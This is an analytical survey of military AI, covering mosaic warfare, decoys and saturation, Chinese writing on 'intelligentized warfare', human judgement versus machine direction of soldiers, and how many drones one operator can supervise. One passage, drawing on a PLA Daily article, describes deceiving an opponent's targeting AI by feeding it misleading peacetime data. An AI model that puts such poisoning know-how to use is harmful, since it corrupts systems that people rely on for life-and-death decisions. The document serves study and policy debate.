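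### Many small units in many combinations

Mosaic warfare, a concept from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, uses large numbers of machines mainly to confuse an opponent, whereas precise mass uses them to make destroying an opponent cheaper. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, gave the concept its fullest treatment. DARPA paid for the study, and Patt had been a deputy director of the DARPA office that developed the idea, so the study was hardly neutral.

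Clark and colleagues contrast two theories of victory. Under an "attrition-centric" theory, a force tries to destroy enough of the enemy's forces that the enemy can no longer fight. Under a "decision-centric" one, it seeks decision advantage by making sound decisions faster than the enemy or making the enemy's decisions harder. It makes them harder by creating several problems at once, ideally such that solving one makes another worse. For example, an air-defence commander who switches on a radar to find approaching drones reveals the radar's position to missiles that home in on its signal, but leaving it off lets the drones arrive unseen. If ground vehicles are approaching the same site, moving the radar to safety may put it in their path.

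The US military has trouble creating many such problems because it relies on a few expensive ships, aircraft and formations that each do everything. A destroyer finds targets, decides what to attack and fires the missiles, and it is so valuable that other ships have to protect it. Clark and colleagues suggested that a frigate and several uncrewed vessels could replace a group of three destroyers. They proposed starting by moving a tenth of planned procurement spending to smaller units, which they thought could buy more than $100 billion worth of them by 2035.

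Clark and colleagues measure the effect by counting the ways a force can complete an attack. Each attack needs a sensor to find the target, a command unit to direct the attack and a weapon to carry it out. One destroyer working alone has one of each, so it has one combination. If it is replaced by nine small vessels, three for each job, that can all work with one another, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The table extends this example.

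| Force | Possible combinations | After losing one vessel |
|---|---|---|
| One destroyer | 1 | 0 |
| Nine small vessels, three for each job | 27 | 18 |
| Eighteen small vessels, six for each job | 216 | 180 |
| Nine small vessels that can each do any one job at a time | 504 | 336 |

Doubling the fleet from nine vessels to 18 multiplies the number of combinations by eight. Letting vessels switch jobs increases it even more, so the study recommends machines that can serve as a sensor in one attack and a decoy or radio relay in the next. The study's "complexity score" is the natural logarithm of the number of combinations, which is 0 for the destroyer, about 3.3 for nine specialised vessels and about 5.4 for 18.

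Three destroyers that shared all their data would also have 27 combinations, since any ship's radar could guide any other ship's missile. But sinking one destroyer removes a sensor, a command unit and a weapon together and leaves eight combinations, while sinking one of the nine small vessels leaves 18. Clark and colleagues accept that large ships could in theory create complexity, but argue that they are too expensive to buy in the numbers needed to do so in practice.

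DARPA gives a smaller example, in which four F-16s face four enemy fighters. Sending four inexpensive drones ahead, each with a different sensor or weapon, gives the American commander more options and the enemy pilots more to think about. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) calls this an "optionality advantage".

However, counting combinations can exaggerate the opponent's difficulty. An opponent who faces 27 possible attacks may need only one response, such as sinking the three command vessels or leaving the area. The difficulty depends on how many of the combinations require different responses, which the complexity score does not measure.

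### People command and machines assign

No staff could keep track of all these combinations by hand, so Clark and colleagues divide the work between "human command" and "machine control". A commander who wants to disable a coastal radar by midnight enters the task, its priority, the acceptable risk and an estimate of the enemy's strength. Orchestration software then lists the units it can reach by radio, and the commander decides which to make available. Each unit bids for the task according to its position, speed and equipment, much as a ride-sharing company matches drivers with passengers. The software assembles the bids into several plans, and the commander either picks one or changes the task and runs the software again.

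Clark and colleagues think that mission command as practised today would lose a contest of decision-making. A junior officer who has lost contact with headquarters has no planning staff and tends to fall back on habit or the textbook, which the enemy also knows. Software could do the work of a staff for that officer. It might also propose plans that no human staff would consider, including some with a lower estimated chance of success that could do better in practice because the enemy doesn't expect them. That is possible, but commanders would have to approve a plan that the software rates as worse, relying on a surprise effect that it can't easily measure.

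### The observe–orient–decide–act cycle

John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot turned military theorist, divided fighting into a repeating cycle of four steps. A force observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do and acts. Boyd recommended attacking the enemy's orientation above all. An opponent who can see every unit but misunderstands what they are for will make bad decisions, and will decide slowly after noticing the mistake.

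Clark and colleagues follow Boyd because they think cheap sensors and commercial satellites have made it almost impossible to hide. If the enemy will see the nine vessels anyway, the best hope is that it can't tell which of them matters. The many combinations in mosaic warfare are meant to slow the enemy's "orient" step, and the software is meant to speed up the friendly side's "decide" step.

Autonomy can shorten the cycle by removing messages and waiting. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stops, fires and drives away after ten minutes. A remotely controlled drone sees it and takes two minutes to send video to a headquarters. Analysts need four minutes to identify the launcher, an officer needs three to approve an attack, and a second drone needs three to reach the site. The attack arrives after 12 minutes, when the launcher has already left. If software aboard the first drone recognises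 the launcher in a few seconds and alerts the second drone directly, the attack arrives in little more than three minutes.

These times are invented, but the example shows which delays autonomy can remove. It cut observing, orienting and deciding from nine minutes to a few seconds but did not shorten the three-minute flight, so an even faster computer would make hardly any difference. The officer could have spent 30 seconds, or even five minutes, looking at the picture, and the drone would still have arrived in time. Whether speed requires removing the person therefore depends on how long the target stays put and how long the other steps take.

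A faster cycle is also no advantage if the enemy can predict it. If the drones always attack the first thing that looks like a launcher, the enemy can set out a plywood decoy and learn where the drones come from. Clark and colleagues want both speed and unpredictability, but these can conflict. A commander who rejects the first set of plans and runs the software again may get a less predictable attack, but, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge, each repetition uses up some of the time the software saved.

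### Decoys and saturation

Any defence can handle only so many threats at a time. Scharre (2015), in *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity*, explains that missile batteries run out of missiles, guns can point in only one direction at a time, and even a laser, which costs little to fire, generally needs several seconds on each target. Some machines in a large enough salvo will therefore get through. Losing individual machines weakens the salvo only gradually, so losses matter less than they would in a small force of expensive aircraft.

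Wayne Hughes, a US Navy officer and researcher, worked out equations for this kind of fighting. Their central idea is that the number of missiles that hit equals the number that would have hit minus the number the defender stops. If a battery can stop 20 missiles before it has to reload, an attack by 15 accurate missiles scores no hits and an attack by 30 scores ten. Davis draws on Hughes to explain how a weaker but dispersed fleet can destroy a stronger one if the weaker fleet's first salvo contains more missiles than the stronger fleet's defences can stop.

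Decoys let an attacker exceed that limit cheaply. Suppose 25 decoys accompany the 15 missiles, and the defender can't tell them apart. The battery stops 20 of the 40 objects. On average, seven or eight of those are missiles, and the other seven or eight missiles get through. The United States already has a small uncrewed aircraft for this purpose, the miniature air-launched decoy, which deceives enemy radars or, in a second version, jams them.

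Sorting real threats from decoys also takes time. If the officers at an air-defence post need 20 seconds to judge each contact, they need 20 minutes for 60 contacts. A propeller-driven drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 60 kilometres in that time. The officers can fire at everything and empty their launchers, or examine each contact and get to the last ones too late. Decoys that carry no warhead therefore help the attacker use up either missiles that the defenders cannot quickly replace or the time they need to respond to real threats.

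RAND's analysts propose making deception continuous. Their "fog of war machines", as ScienceBlog describes them, are software that directs decoys, produces false radio traffic and times real movements to the gaps between satellite passes. The analysts argue that even very powerful AI would struggle against such deception because combining reports from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method can solve the problem quickly in every case. This is a weaker barrier than it sounds, since planning delivery routes is also NP-hard and software routinely finds good routes. Their better argument is that no amount of computing can supply information that the sensors never collected. If a decoy and a missile look the same to every available sensor, a more intelligent defender still can't tell them apart.

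### Chinese writing on "intelligentized warfare"

Chinese officers have developed many of the same ideas. The Chinese government first mentioned "intelligentized warfare" in 2019, according to the Hudson Institute, but military writers were already discussing it. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?* quotes a prediction of "entirely new models of command and control" from a July 2018 article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

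*Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarises a PLA Daily article of 17 March, which uses Lanchester's law to argue that swarms of cheap, mass-produced drones could win by numbers. According to the article, victory depends on cost control, mass production and a steady supply of drones to the units that use them, while morale and endurance matter less because drones don't get tired or frightened. Lanchester's square law describes machines that keep shooting, so it supports this argument much better for some swarms than for one-way drones. CNA (2025), a US research organisation, found other Chinese specialists discussing swarms that might supplement or even replace many crewed platforms. Chinese military researchers quoted by the South China Morning Post expected cheap drones to make "unmanned attrition warfare" and "unmanned guerrilla warfare" possible at sea.

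Chinese writers disagree about human control, and sometimes contradict themselves. The US Naval War College translated two articles from People's Navy, the Chinese navy's official newspaper. One of them, *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), praises machines that find, identify and attack targets without control from the rear, "based on operational authority given beforehand". Like the advocates of mosaic warfare, Zhao and Su value the time this saves, because important targets appear suddenly and do not stay long. The arrangement closely resembles Petraeus and Flanagan's "autonomy from launch".

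Their evidence is weaker than their reasoning. They cite the American killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, which involved a Reaper, an aircraft that people fly remotely. They also describe a palm-sized robot called "Killer Bee", supposedly displayed at a UN weapons conference in November 2017. The robot almost certainly comes from *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film that campaigners showed there to argue for a ban.

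The other translated article, Zhang Long's *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, expects swarms and mixed teams of people and machines to become the main way of fighting. Zhang predicts that new weapon systems will "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model", but insists that soldiers and ordinary people will still determine the outcome of a war. Both claims can be true if people keep making the political and strategic decisions while machines take over many of the tactical ones. The March 2026 article in PLA Daily similarly leaves strategic judgement, planning and the response to sudden developments to people.

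CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* found that most of the Chinese writers it examined thought machines could not replace human creativity and flexibility, while a minority expected machines to replace people completely because future war would be too fast and complex. McCauley suggests that relying on human control could limit what the PLA gains from autonomy. The Chinese writings are newspaper and journal articles, which show what Chinese officers debate and teach rather than what rules a Chinese drone unit would follow in a war.

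Chinese writers have paid particular attention to attacking an opponent's AI. According to a PLA Daily (2021) article, before the 1944 Normandy landings the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft over Calais for each one they sent over Normandy, and dropped two tonnes of bombs around Calais for each tonne on Normandy. German analysts who trusted the totals expected the invasion at Calais. The article predicts that as machines learn from data to identify targets and plan attacks, deception will be aimed at machines as well as people, both in peacetime and in war. A machine that learned from deceptive peacetime data could still be misled by it in battle.

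The CNA study found the same aim among other Chinese writers, who also expected armies to disable each other's computers. According to War on the Rocks, modern military networks may become so complex that only AI can analyse and attack them in real time. It argues that the PLA's ultimate goal is to adapt its own network faster than its opponent can. The Hudson Institute describes a broader Chinese aim of using AI to control the will of presidents, legislators and commanders, which would make swarms only a small part of intelligentized warfare.

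Chinese experts also have doubts about their own side. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. The experts writing in them saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but many worried that the PLA was behind in developing and fielding it. Those articles are at least four years old, which is a long time in this field. The concern in the PLA Daily article on data is less likely to become outdated. The article told officers to collect data from several sources, check it repeatedly, and not let it replace their own thinking.

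### Communications, software and the opponent's reply

The 27 combinations of the nine small vessels exist only while all nine can communicate. If jamming splits them into three groups, each with one sensor, one command vessel and one weapon, only three combinations are left. If it separates all the sensors from all the weapons, none are left. The retired US Air Force general David Deptula and his co-authors, quoted in Breaking Defense (2019), warn that China intends to attack American data links and command posts to blind commanders and paralyse their forces.

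Clark and colleagues expect jamming and design their command system around it. Each commander would control whichever units were within reach, and software would predict what the others were doing until contact returned. This is more realistic than a plan that needs a perfect network, but a force split into many small groups loses some of the variety meant to confuse the enemy. They also assume that at least one unit in each force can contact its commander from time to time, and that different services' equipment can exchange data. RAND's analysts expect mission command to survive even with very capable AI, because front-line units and headquarters will still know different things, and better software at either end does not transfer that knowledge between them.

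The software must also be good enough to plan with and hard to fool. Clark and colleagues assumed that a suitable control system could exist and used a simplified stand-in for it. AI has improved enormously since 2020, so building the planner is probably a smaller obstacle now, but finding the right data for it may be as hard as before. According to the study, there are few recordings of jamming against real enemy radars, so software may have to learn from simulated or imitation radars. An enemy can also keep some radar settings secret until a war begins, so the software will be least reliable in the first battle, when commanders have had no chance to learn where it fails.

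The hardest assumption to check is that confusion will slow the opponent or cause it to make more mistakes. The CSBA wargames could not show whether it does, because they used a scripted enemy. An opponent may not need to understand what the small vessels are doing if it can sink the large ships that brought them. Clark and colleagues rely on traditional units to carry many of the small units forward, or on stores placed nearby before the war. Those traditional units and stores are much easier to identify than the role of one boat among nine.

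Opponents can build swarms too. Scharre (2014) warned that much of the necessary technology would be widely available, and a later CSBA study suggests that American and Chinese efforts may end in parity. According to the study, the United States may have an advantage in mission command, because China seems to be building a highly centralised system with networks that the United States could attack. If both sides succeed in confusing each other, neither necessarily makes better decisions than before, and each has a reason to stop trying to tell the decoys from the missiles. An air-defence commander with 40 objects approaching and 20 seconds to examine each one may let the machines fire at all of them.

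## Two rival forecasts: more need for human judgement, or machines that direct people

Advocates of mosaic warfare assume that a small human staff will direct obedient machines. Two pairs of scholars doubt this, for opposite reasons. Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who studies technology and war, expect armies to need more human judgement, from more people. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect AI to give orders to many soldiers.

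### Cheap prediction, scarce judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as recognising a tank in a photograph. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. They argue that, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper, good data and clear judgement become more valuable when machines make prediction easier. Good data and clear judgement both tend to be scarce in war. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) makes the argument at greater length.

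Supplying drone units with batteries is a clear task. Records show how many batteries each brigade uses, and software can predict tomorrow's demand. A person only has to judge how much worse a shortage is than a surplus. If an officer decides that being one battery short is nine times as bad as having one too many, the software should send enough to meet demand on 90 percent of days. The officer decides this once, the software applies it to every brigade, and the next day's records show how good the prediction was. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies to automate many such tasks completely.

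Deciding whether to attack a truck near a town is much less clear. Suppose software gives a 90 percent probability that the truck is carrying shells and a 10 percent probability that it is carrying refugees. Call the value of destroying the shells V and the harm of killing the refugees H. Leaving the law aside, the attack does more good than harm on average only if:

0.9 × V > 0.1 × H

H must be less than nine times V. An officer who thinks the harm is five times the value would attack, and one who thinks it is 20 times would not, although both accept the same prediction. The right ratio can change within hours, for example if ceasefire talks begin. The 90 percent estimate may also be wrong if the enemy has started disguising its ammunition trucks.

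Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by these two difficulties:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do better (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (weapons may hit the wrong targets) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

*From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article, adds that operators can, at least in principle, check software that identifies enemy vehicles, for example, and retrain it if it is wrong, but that a plan for a military operation has no correct answer to check it against.

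The distinction also affects who holds authority. If officers can specify their judgement in advance, one decision covers many cases and power moves to the top. A commander who authorises 100 strikes before launch is relying on this. Power moves down when somebody has to judge each new prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay think combat mostly requires this case-by-case judgement, partly because opponents will try to make judgement harder. An enemy facing software that is good at finding tanks might hide them among civilians, feed the software false data or spread disinformation to divide an alliance. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make some wars longer and less decisive.

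Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) explains why success in business may not carry over to combat. Companies have plenty of data and many chances to practise, and courts enforce their contracts. Lindsay cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas pointed out that military software became reliable through repairs in the field, with programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter. A missile defence system would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes. This objection is now weaker for Ukraine, which has years of combat data and updates its drone software often, but it still applies to the opening battle of a new war.

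Even if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that judgement becomes more valuable, armies won't necessarily need more people to exercise it. If one general's judgement could guide a million machines, it would be extremely valuable, but the army would need only one general. Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast of wider human involvement depends on how often people cannot write their judgements down in advance.

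### More responsibility for junior leaders

The people who judge individual cases are often young. In 1999 Charles Krulak, a US Marine general, wrote of the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose decisions in a small fight can have large political consequences. Goldfarb and Lindsay think the corporal will now also have to be a "talented hacker". For example, a corporal leading a drone team might notice that the enemy has begun moving shells in civilian vans, realise that the recognition software will miss this, and have to decide whether to change its settings or stop relying on it.

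Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, also argues that AI makes people more important throughout the chain of command. The OODA loop is Boyd's observe–orient–decide–act cycle. Johnson thinks machines can help with observing but can't reliably orient, because orienting draws on experience, culture and an understanding of politics, and because battles seldom repeat the patterns in a machine's training data. Junior leaders would have to judge whether a prediction is reliable, whether acting on it is ethical, and when the system needs adjusting.

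But Johnson thinks this burden will probably be too great and that better training and recruitment are unlikely to solve the problem. A hurried lieutenant might alter the software without permission and end up working against the aims of the campaign. The same sensors and software also let senior officers watch small fights as they happen, and Johnson fears that "tactical generals" will take over their subordinates' decisions. Junior officers would then get little practice at making decisions and be unready when jamming cut them off from the general.

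*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, which builds on Johnson's work, describes another danger. As confidence in AI grows, junior leaders who are short of time will tend to follow its recommendations without examining them. The strategic corporal would then have great responsibility but mostly carry out a computer's choices.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Paul Scharre (2015) called a team of people and machines led by a person a "centaur". He took the idea from advanced chess, in which players use a program to evaluate moves but choose the moves themselves. Garry Kasparov founded advanced chess after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In a military centaur, people command the mission and machines do the work that needs speed or precision. Scharre thought that people would remain necessary because machine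 intelligence was "brittle": it failed badly outside the conditions it was built for.

Chess is a less encouraging example now, because the best programs are so strong that a human partner rarely improves their play. This shows that a centaur's advantage can be temporary, though it doesn't refute Scharre, because war is far less orderly than chess.

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect many teams to resemble the minotaur instead, a bull's head on a human body, with machines directing people. They observe that AI has progressed faster at thinking than robots have at physical work. Software can combine reports from drones, satellites and radio intercepts and rank targets faster than any human staff. Robots still struggle to cross mud, clear a building, load a gun or repair a ship's engine. They think the success of drones has obscured this, because drones meet few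 obstacles in the air and don't have to handle objects. Mud caused trouble in the all-uncrewed assault near Kharkiv, which supports their view.

Their main civilian example is an Amazon warehouse. An algorithm stores goods wherever they will be quickest to collect, so workers can't find anything without it. A handheld device shows them where to go and what to pick up. Similarly, logistics software sets many truck drivers' routes and monitors their speed.

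Soldiers could come under a machine's direction without anyone deciding that they should. The US Army has sought an AI "battlefield assistant" for a headset that overlays tactical information on what a soldier sees. The headset might warn a squad leader of a machine gun behind a wall, based on video from a drone that the squad can't see. If the software has been right 50 times before, a squad leader who ignores it risks other people's lives, so squad leaders gradually come to treat its advice as an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this has already happened with some automatic guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Scharre called such a system a centaur because a person must authorise each engagement, but if that person almost never refuses, it is a minotaur.

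By this standard, an FPV pilot who flies into whichever truck the orchestration software assigns is part of a minotaur. Sparrow and Henschke think that even generals could be machines in the long term. AI learns games well by playing them repeatedly, so an AI could learn to command if simulations of war became accurate enough. They expect armies led by AI to defeat centaurs, which would pressure every army to adopt AI command.

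They concede that the contrast is exaggerated. A squad with an AI leader might serve under a human captain, and elected politicians would presumably set an AI general's aims. The same force could therefore be a centaur at the top and a minotaur at the bottom. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, describes thinking in an AI-equipped force as spread across people, data, models, interfaces and institutions, which makes it even harder to say who or what directs the force.

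### Is it wrong for machines to command soldiers?

Sparrow and Henschke find strong moral arguments for minotaurs. Better coordination could prevent soldiers from killing their own side, and faster targeting would expose them to less enemy fire. A country fighting for a just cause also has a moral reason to field the force most likely to win.

One objection to minotaur forces is that an AI general might waste soldiers' lives, for example by sending them to clear the way for a valuable robot. Sparrow and Henschke reply that this is partly a doubt about the machine's competence, which would fade if these forces kept more of their soldiers alive. A deeper objection draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat others merely as tools. It is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers the respect this requires. A related objection from republican political thought is that people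 subject to arbitrary power are not free, and a machine can't take part in the exchange of reasons that makes power accountable.

But human generals also send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes, often without explaining why, so Sparrow and Henschke doubt that command by machines is as distinctive as it first appears. They still feel something is wrong with it, because it seems to imply that machines are better or more important than people. With language models, an AI commander could now explain any order fluently, but a soldier could not easily tell whether the explanation was the real basis for the order.

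They expect the law to hold some human further up the chain of command responsible for an AI's decisions. They reach no verdict on whether armies should use minotaurs, because that depends on whether respect for persons outweighs the lives minotaurs might save and the battles they might win. An army that rejected minotaurs would need much better robots for physical work, and governments would have to consider whether an international ban was desirable or feasible. Such an army would also have trouble defending autonomous weapons, because it is hard to see how it could be right for a machine to kill a person if it is wrong for a machine to tell a person what to do.

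### The forecasts and AI since 2025

Lindsay returned to his forecast in March 2026, in an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished. US forces had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran. Planners used Maven to identify possible targets and Anthropic's Claude to help sort the information and set priorities. Lindsay argues that this was possible only because of decades of experience and the work of countless people, and that AI is making humans more important in war. He also thinks Israel's loose rules of engagement probably explain more of the civilian deaths in Gaza than deference to its targeting software.

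The Iranian campaign does not show which forecast is right. AI-assisted targeting still needed a large organisation, but setting priorities is close to what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement, and the number of targets does not reveal how much of that judgement the planners exercised. They were leading a centaur, in which people direct the machine, if they chose the criteria and examined the results, but were closer to a minotaur, in which the machine directs people, if they mostly accepted the ranking.

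Armies may neglect judgement even if they need more of it. Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was working to keep its AI users' thinking sharp, or even monitoring how AI affects them. A former senior military official told the magazine that planners use up their prepared targets after about two weeks of any conflict, and then face growing pressure to find more.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, reject the idea that commanders will become agents of AI systems. They draw on two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In one, a team asked an AI system called Donovan for a plan, and the plan ignored resource limits. The players noticed this after 30 minutes, but one still objected that "The machine said it was okay." In the other, students had to respond to a Chinese cyber-attack, and the instructor noticed that neither they nor the AI had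 considered Taiwan.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that current AI can't reason about situations without precedent, and that armies should protect human command. Their evidence is anecdotal, and Donovan was running GPT-4o, a 2024 model that later models far surpass. The students overlooked Taiwan too, so the second exercise is weak evidence of a difference between people and machines. The first exercise supports Sparrow and Henschke at least as much as it supports Wilcox and Metcalf, because a player deferred to software that was plainly wrong. Soldiers may likewise obey a machine even when its bad advice gives them a reason not to.

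AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of steps on their own, are a more serious challenge to Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where Scharre worked when he wrote about centaurs, expects armed forces to adopt agents within a few years for work ranging from maintenance to cyberattacks. CNAS (2026) also warns that general-purpose AI fails in new ways and is vulnerable to manipulation. Executives at Scale AI, which makes Donovan and would profit from selling agents, go further. They want networks of agents to monitor a battle, plan and act, according to The Washington Times (2026).

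Older software needed exact rules, but officers can give an agent their priorities in ordinary language and let it apply them to cases nobody listed. They can therefore specify more of their judgement in advance, which makes the centralised version of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument more likely. Lindsay left this open in 2022, asking when people would automate judgement, or whether parts of it could never be automated (Georgia Tech, 2022). His firmest answer, in *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024), is that AI can't decide what is worth killing and dying for. A government would probably give up that decision last, but very few people make it.

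*Losing the Loop*, published by INSS at the US National Defense University, finds that as autonomy increases, judgement moves into system design and policy, and nobody deliberates at the point of action. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, warned in November that the urge to act first is turning Boyd's cycle into a one-way path from prediction to action. Both suggest that armies may skip judgement even where they would benefit from more of it.

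AI agents strengthen Sparrow and Henschke's claim that machines will direct people. The spread of drones weakens their claim that people will serve as the minotaur's body, because a drone can carry an explosive to its target without a soldier. In a mostly uncrewed force, the minotaur's human part would increasingly be the people who load, launch and repair the machines.

### Staffing and rank

None of these scholars gives staffing figures, so the table partly extends their arguments to a mostly uncrewed force.

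| Position | Goldfarb and Lindsay | Johnson | Sparrow and Henschke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crews | Fewer people steering, more checking data and targets | More need to understand and question the software | Mostly physical work that software directs |
| Junior leaders | More authority, education and technical skill | More responsibility than they can probably handle | Carry out an AI's choices, or give way to AI squad leaders |
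| Headquarters staff | Fewer clerks, but more analysts and coordinators | Risk losing touch with front-line units | Fewer planners and targeting officers |
| Generals | Set aims and settle more disagreements | Tempted to run small fights | Some might eventually be machines |

Current recruitment fits the minotaur forecast slightly better at the lowest level. An FPV crew assistant in Ukraine trains for three months at most. That may be enough to learn how to arm and launch a drone, but it is far too little to produce the politically astute hacker whom Goldfarb and Lindsay think a front-line team will need.

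## How many machines one person can supervise

Each person in an uncrewed force will have to supervise more machines than an FPV pilot does today, whether they check targets or carry out a computer's instructions. Fan-out is the engineering term for the number of machines one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Published figures range from one to well over 100, mostly because the person's job differs so much between studies.

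### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper from Brigham Young University, studied simulated robots that had to reach targets scattered among obstacles. A person gives a robot an instruction, the robot works on it for a while, and then it needs another. One person can run more robots if they work longer between instructions or if each instruction takes less time. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, explain the usual form of the idea:

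FO = NT/IT + 1

Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, is NT/IT + 1. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can leave a machine alone before it performs unacceptably, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to deal with it. If a reconnaissance drone can search by itself for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of its operator's attention, the fan-out is 300/30 + 1, or 11. While one drone searches alone, the operator has just enough time to deal with ten others.

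Either doubling the neglect time to 600 seconds or halving the interaction time to 15 seconds would raise the fan-out to 21. A pilot who steers a drone continuously cannot neglect it at all, so the fan-out is one.

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting simulated robots run until they got stuck, but this gave much longer times than they found with real users. Users stepped in when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave robots shorter tasks than the robots could have managed. A manufacturer that measures how long its drone can fly without help will probably overestimate how long a cautious operator will leave it alone.

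Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots. If interaction time in the example rose from 30 to 40 seconds as the operator took on more drones, the fan-out would be 8.5 instead of 11.

### Waiting for the operator

The formula is accurate only under the ideal conditions that Nehme and Cummings describe. Machines must need help one at a time, and the operator must respond immediately and always attend to the right machine. These conditions are unlikely in combat. If a jammer disrupts all 11 drones at once, the operator will not start dealing with the last one for 300 seconds.

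Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added three kinds of waiting to the calculation. A drone waits during an interaction while the operator works out what to do about it. It waits in a queue while the operator deals with another drone. And it waits when the operator has lost awareness of the situation and doesn't realise that it needs help. The interaction wait is already part of IT, so only the other two, together called WT, go into the new formula:

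FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Twelve people took part in the test, nine of whom were military officers or in officer training. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones followed planned routes, but the operator had to change the plans when targets or threats changed. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven such changes and one with 13.

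The software had four versions, each used by three people. One showed the drones' schedule as a table, and another as a timeline. A third also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds, so the operator was on the loop.

In the busier sessions, allowing for waiting time cut the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The 36 percent cut was for the version that fired unless vetoed, in which the operator handled only exceptions. Cuts of that range would reduce the 11 drones in the earlier example to between about seven and about four. These figures only illustrate the effect, because the percentages come from one simulated mission and may not hold for another. In the same example, an average wait of only 20 seconds would reduce the number to seven,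 and a wait of 70 seconds would reduce it to four.

Lost awareness caused most of the waiting, 63 percent of it in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones. Cummings and Mitchell counted a delay as lost awareness only if a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing else. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. More free time would not necessarily have helped these operators, because they did not notice that they needed to act.

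The software that offered suggestions seems to have made matters worse. Its users spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. In the busier sessions, they could not effectively control even the four they had. Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from these results because only three people used each version.

In earlier studies, people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the example, each drone takes up 30 seconds of every 330, or about 9 percent of the operator's time. Seven drones keep the operator busy 64 percent of the time and eight keep them busy 73 percent, so a 70 percent limit on busy time also gives a maximum of about seven drones.

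The simulated drones and software in this experiment are about 20 years old. Today's drones can probably do more between instructions, and software can alert operators to many problems they might miss. The numbers are therefore out of date, but the method is still useful. Designers can increase the time a drone can work without attention (NT) and reduce the time an operator spends on each interaction with it (IT), but they must also deal with the problems that neither the software nor the operator notices.

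### DARPA's swarm experiments

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme tried to raise the limit by letting one person direct a group of machines with a single command. Its goal was six or more uncrewed vehicles per person, according to Defense Update's *DARPA Teaches Drones to Collaborate (Under Human Supervision)*. At the time, each aircraft usually had at least one operator.

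DARPA (2019) describes CODE's main demonstration, in the Arizona desert. Six real drones flew with up to 14 simulated ones and carried out their missions even without communications or satellite navigation. Earlier drones that lost contact went back to their last programmed mission, but these shared information with one another and adapted to new threats. They used prepared group tactics, much like a sports team's plays. The real drones had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the software was meant for. DARPA's account includes no measure of how hard the operators worked.

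DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme, or OFFSET, used far more machines. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), the programme held six field exercises, and two contractor teams brought more than 300 air and ground robots to the last one, at a mock town on an army base in November 2021. Northrop Grumman led one team and Raytheon BBN the other. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of the Raytheon team's commanders and answered the title question "Yes!" All three researchers belonged to that team.

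The robots were small drones and wheeled vehicles. They searched the town for printed tags that stood for civilians, hostile fighters, explosives and a high-value target, and then had to secure the target. Some tags could "disable" a robot over a Bluetooth link. The commander viewed a three-dimensional model of the town through a virtual-reality headset, and launched parts of a prepared plan or issued new orders, such as to survey a particular building. Software usually picked the robots for each order, and the robots found their own routes.

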